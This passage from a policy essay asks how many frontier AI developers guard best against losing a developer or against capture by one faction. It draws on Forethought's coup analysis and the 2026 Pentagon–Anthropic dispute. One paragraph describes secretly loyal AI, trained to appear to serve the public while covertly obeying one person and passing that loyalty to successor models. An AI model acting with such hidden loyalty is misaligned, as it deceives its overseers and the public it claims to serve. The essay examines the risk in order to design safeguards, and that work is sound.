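Suppose that a programme has a 10 percent chance of losing any given performer in a year, through bankruptcy, an accident, sabotage or a government order. Suppose also that a fifth of these losses are common-cause failures, which strike every performer at once. Each performer then has an 8 percent chance of a loss of its own, and all of them share a 2 percent chance of going down together. With m performers, the chance of losing everyone in a year is

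0.02 + 0.08^m

The first term is the chance of a shared loss, and the second is the chance that every performer suffers its own separate loss in the same year. The sum ignores a tiny overlap between the two. The table compares the result with the chance of a leak from the earlier calculation, which assumed that 200 people in all have access to the weights. All the probabilities are invented.

| Yearly chance | 1 performer | 2 performers | 3 performers | 10 performers |
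|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing every performer, no shared losses | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| Losing every performer, a fifth shared | 10% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Losing every performer, half shared | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| At least one leak of the weights | 22% | 26% | 30% | 51% |

If a fifth of losses are shared, a second performer cuts the risk of losing everyone by more than 7 percentage points and adds about 4 points of leak risk. That is worthwhile even if a leak would be somewhat worse than losing every performer. A third cuts the risk of losing everyone by only 0.6 points and adds 3.7 points of leak risk, so it is worth having only if losing everyone would be more than six times as bad as a leak. A fourth adds even less protection while still raising the leak risk, so losing everyone would have to be about 75 times as bad as a leak to justify it.

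Shared losses matter most, because no number of performers can reduce the risk below the shared 2 percent, or below 5 percent if half of losses are shared. Cutting the shared risk from 2 percent to 1 would lower the total risk more than going from three performers to ten. The obvious way to cut it is to use different chips, software and testing companies. Even with no shared losses, a third performer would add only 0.9 percentage points of protection, because two would already be very safe.

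The formula also assumes that the government replaces a lost performer within the year. If it replaced nobody for five years, the chance of losing every performer in that time would be about 20 percent with two performers and 13 percent with three. Adding the third would raise the chance of a leak over those years from 78 to 83 percent. A third performer would then be worth having if the two disasters were equally bad, but a fourth still would not.

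The 10 percent figure is too high for institutions that a government is determined to keep. Neither Los Alamos nor Livermore has closed in 74 years. The figure is more plausible for AI companies, especially if it includes temporary losses, such as when the June export order made Anthropic switch off two models. Customers could turn to OpenAI or Google in the meantime, but a similar order to every developer would have caused a shared loss.

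The leak row is also probably too favourable to large programmes. If each performer needed its own 200 people with access to the weights, even a second performer would raise the chance of a leak from 22 to about 40 percent. But the row assumes that all performers hold the same weights, and rivals with their own models expose less.

A rival company with its own models is useful as insurance only if it is good enough to take over when another is lost. Several American companies probably meet that standard in 2026. Livermore did not meet it in the autumn of 1954, when it was two years old and had more than a thousand employees but had not yet built a bomb that worked properly.

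## Several developers as a safeguard against capture by one faction

Livermore protected the United States against the loss of Los Alamos, but the same government directed both laboratories. Many people who favor having several AI developers also want protection against the government. They fear that if there were only one frontier project, a president, a few officials or a company's executives could use it to take or keep power illegitimately.

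### Why one project would concentrate power

Forethought describes three ways in which merging the Western developers would concentrate power.

Merging the developers into a single project would remove the rivals and give that project all their resources. The people best able to expose its misconduct would work for it. It would also have less reason to prove that its AI serves users and not the people who run the project.

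If one project had no competitors, everyone else would have less access to advanced AI, because the project could keep its best systems to itself. Competing companies have to sell better products sooner and more cheaply. The loss of access would matter much more once AI can do far more than answer questions.

A single project would also be closer to the government, because the president and other officials have limited time and can involve themselves more deeply in one project than in five.

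Forethought concluded, with great uncertainty, that centralizing was "probably net bad". It expected China to speed up its own work in response to a merger, which would cancel much of the benefit, and it thought the government could regulate the worst effects of competition between Western companies. It could be wrong on either point, and it acknowledged that someone might design a single project with strong enough safeguards. It considered the number of projects less important than how well the government designs either arrangement.

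The case for several developers depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from this below 10 percent, and it has not modelled how to weigh that risk against the risk of dictatorship. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent could accept the argument about concentrated power and still prefer a single project if it would be more careful.

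### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three dangers from AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and political strategy.

Even dictators need soldiers and officials who will carry out their orders. A small force can seize power if the rest of the army stays out of it, as ten soldiers did in Ghana in 1981, but those few must still be willing. If AI replaces soldiers and officials and obeys one leader, that leader no longer has to persuade anyone. This could happen without a plot if a president insisted that military AI obey the commander-in-chief and its designers, short of time, did not settle what it should do when an order is illegal.

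An AI could appear to serve the public while secretly working for one person. For example, a chief executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI and order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could do the same to its successors, one of which might eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already built models that hide their goals, but so far the deception is basic, takes a lot of technical work and is easy to discover.

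A few people could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than everyone else's. They could use it to develop weapons in secret, break into the army's systems or find weaknesses in the constitution.

| Danger | What rival developers can do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | Refuse to supply it without legal limits | The leader buys from someone else |
| Secret loyalties | Inspect each other's models, and supply AI that monitors other AI | The inspectors can't see the training data, or their own AI is much weaker |
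| Exclusive access | Sell comparable AI to everyone else | One developer gets far ahead, or all of them hold back their best models |

Having several developers also means having several chief executives who might try to seize power. Forethought still considers the danger significantly higher with one project, because an executive whose rivals have comparable AI can achieve much less. But competition is a weak check on a leader who only wants obedient AI, because that leader needs just one willing supplier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested this check in 2026, although nobody was attempting a coup.

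### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while those terms were in force.

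In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

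Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous products out of sensitive military systems. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

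| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
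| 26 March | Lin blocks the two February orders and one of the designations |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks that court's full bench to rehear the case |

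Several agencies cut Anthropic off within hours of Trump's order. The same day, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". Lin's order does not include OpenAI's contract, so it does not show whether OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. An Anthropic partner with a contract for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor's model.

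The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity, and another from four technology trade associations.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The one before Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. She found that Anthropic did not fit that definition because it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She also found that the government was punishing the company for publicly criticizing it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

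The Washington court applied a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". According to the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of the ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the company's motives were irrelevant. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using the same version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

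Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid every military contractor to do business with Anthropic, as Hegseth did on 27 February.

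The majority's reading of the 2018 law is also hard to limit, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. A secretary could apply it to any developer whose terms he disliked.

By 20 November, the Washington court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) judged that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, that the full court would probably take it. The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, while Lin has set aside the other one.

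### Whether having rivals protected the right to refuse

Having other suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. Hegseth said so at the February meeting, and because agencies had alternatives, the government could order them to drop Claude. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. Lin's rulings protect a company against retaliation for what it says but not against losing the contract.

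Anthropic still had the protection of private customers, money for lawyers and a public platform, which a department of a government project would lack. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it expected to lose billions in revenue if the measures stood, but a judge blocked most of the measures within a month. In a single government project, the people refusing would be employees, who could lose their jobs and perhaps face prosecution if they explained why they refused.

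Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing an improper demand. With n suppliers, the chance that all refuse is 0.5^n, and the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.5^n.

| Suppliers asked | All refuse, so the government can't get what it wants | At least one refuses and can warn the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
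| 3 | 13% | 88% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

More suppliers therefore make a veto less likely and a public warning more likely. Punishing a supplier that refuses weakens the veto further. If the first refusal and its punishment lower each remaining supplier's chance of refusing to 20 percent, the chance that all three refuse falls from 13 percent to 2 percent.

The warning also depends on how the government asks. The Pentagon wanted the same clause in all its AI contracts, so its request was bound to reach any supplier that would object. An official with worse intentions could quietly approach only the most compliant developer. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several independent providers. This would help, because an official who wanted all of a government's military AI to obey one person would need every provider to cooperate.

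A useful comparison is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still caused a public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following year. The warning such refusals give is useful only if Congress, the courts and voters can still act on it.

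Anthropic's refusal put some pressure on the government because its models were hard to replace. In April, while the court cases continued, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited. Rival developers work best as insurance when one can easily take over from another, but easy replacement also reduces the pressure that a refusal puts on the government.

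A supplier's refusal is also only as effective as its control over its model. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A government that already had the weights could break the contract, and the company might never know.

### Safeguards inside a single project

Supporters of a single project can answer that rivals are a crude check and that good rules would work better. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for researchers to object to decisions, with a representative who keeps their names secret. Objections would have to be resolved, not just recorded. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would prepare for an attempted takeover from within.

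She also recommends an alarm system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast alarm is little help if the president is the one abusing the project.

Forethought's coup paper suggests technical rules as well:

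- Separate teams would write the rules for a model's behaviour, turn them into training data and run the training, so that a conspirator would need help in several teams.
- At least two people would review all the code.
- Staff would compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store copies in several places. This would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty already present when training ended.

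The paper also recommends that Congress, the courts and ideally allied governments oversee any central project, and suggests that Congress approve appointments to its top posts. These measures would make a takeover much harder, and a company could adopt most of the technical ones too.

People in power can ignore these safeguards. Forethought argues that a project's internal rules are easier to reverse because they are only policy, whereas a company has to compete to survive. The Anthropic dispute supports this. The law on designations required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin found that Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss any milder measures and that the official negotiating with Anthropic had written the risk assessment. The safeguards mattered in the end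 because Anthropic, as an outside company, could go to court.

A compromise is to let the central project do only the main training and safety tests, and require it to share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would reduce the project's exclusive access. But one organization would still train every model, so a secret loyalty trained into a model could reach all the companies' products.

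### Multinational ownership

Allied countries could also own a project jointly, so that no single government controlled it. Forethought's coup paper cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which created a joint committee of American, British and Canadian representatives for work on the atomic bomb. The United States and Britain also promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945.

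This arrangement didn't last. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, passed a law that largely ended the sharing of atomic information with Britain. Britain gave up its right to consent in 1948. The United States had the factories and the bombs, so its allies had little leverage.

An AI project could back its promises to the allies with technical controls, such as giving each a share of the key to the encrypted weights. But the country where the model runs could still seize the decrypted copy. Splitting the model among countries would make that harder, though any member could then stop the project.

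Developers in different countries would be more independent than those in either arrangement. A British or French frontier company would be largely beyond the reach of a Pentagon designation. But few countries can afford such a company, and it would add another source of leaks and face pressure from its own government.

### How many independent developers are enough

American developers are less independent than their number suggests, because they share a government. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, directed national security agencies to make sure that no company could cut off or degrade AI the agencies depend on. The instruction applies to every supplier, so it weakens each one's ability to resist the government by withdrawing or degrading its service.

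A week later, an export order made Anthropic switch off two models. Just Security, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, traces the order to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Amazon also runs data centres for Anthropic. A government that controlled the few shared suppliers of chips and memory could pressure all the developers at once.

Two developers are the minimum, since a single developer has no rival to check it. Three are much better, because two remain to check each other if the government captures or closes one. Suppose each rival has an independent 50 percent chance of discovering a secret loyalty in another's model. The chance of discovery is then 50 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three, 88 percent with four and 94 percent with five. The gain halves with each added developer, while each one brings another set of secrets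 to protect. If one loyalty in five were undetectable by any known method, no number of rivals could raise the chance above 80 percent.

Three to five developers is therefore a reasonable target, slightly more than the two or three needed to insure against loss. They would need different owners, enough private income to survive losing government contracts and, as far as possible, different suppliers. They would also need permission to inspect each other's models, because a rival that sees only the public product would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty in the model.

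The developers would also have to stay close in ability to check one another. Davidson has estimated a 40 percent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in four months. A developer that reached full automation four months before its rivals could get too far ahead for them to check it. To limit such a lead, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. That would keep rivals closer but put more copies of near-frontier models at risk of theft.

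Funding hundreds of universities and small companies does not meet this need. The teams in the Genesis Mission mostly use models that belong to someone else, so they can't offer the government's opponents comparable AI or take over from a captured developer. Their researchers can still recognize a suspicious result, testify to Congress and move to a new developer if one appears.

But their access depends on the companies and on the government that pays them. In March 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the department that runs Genesis, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's model.
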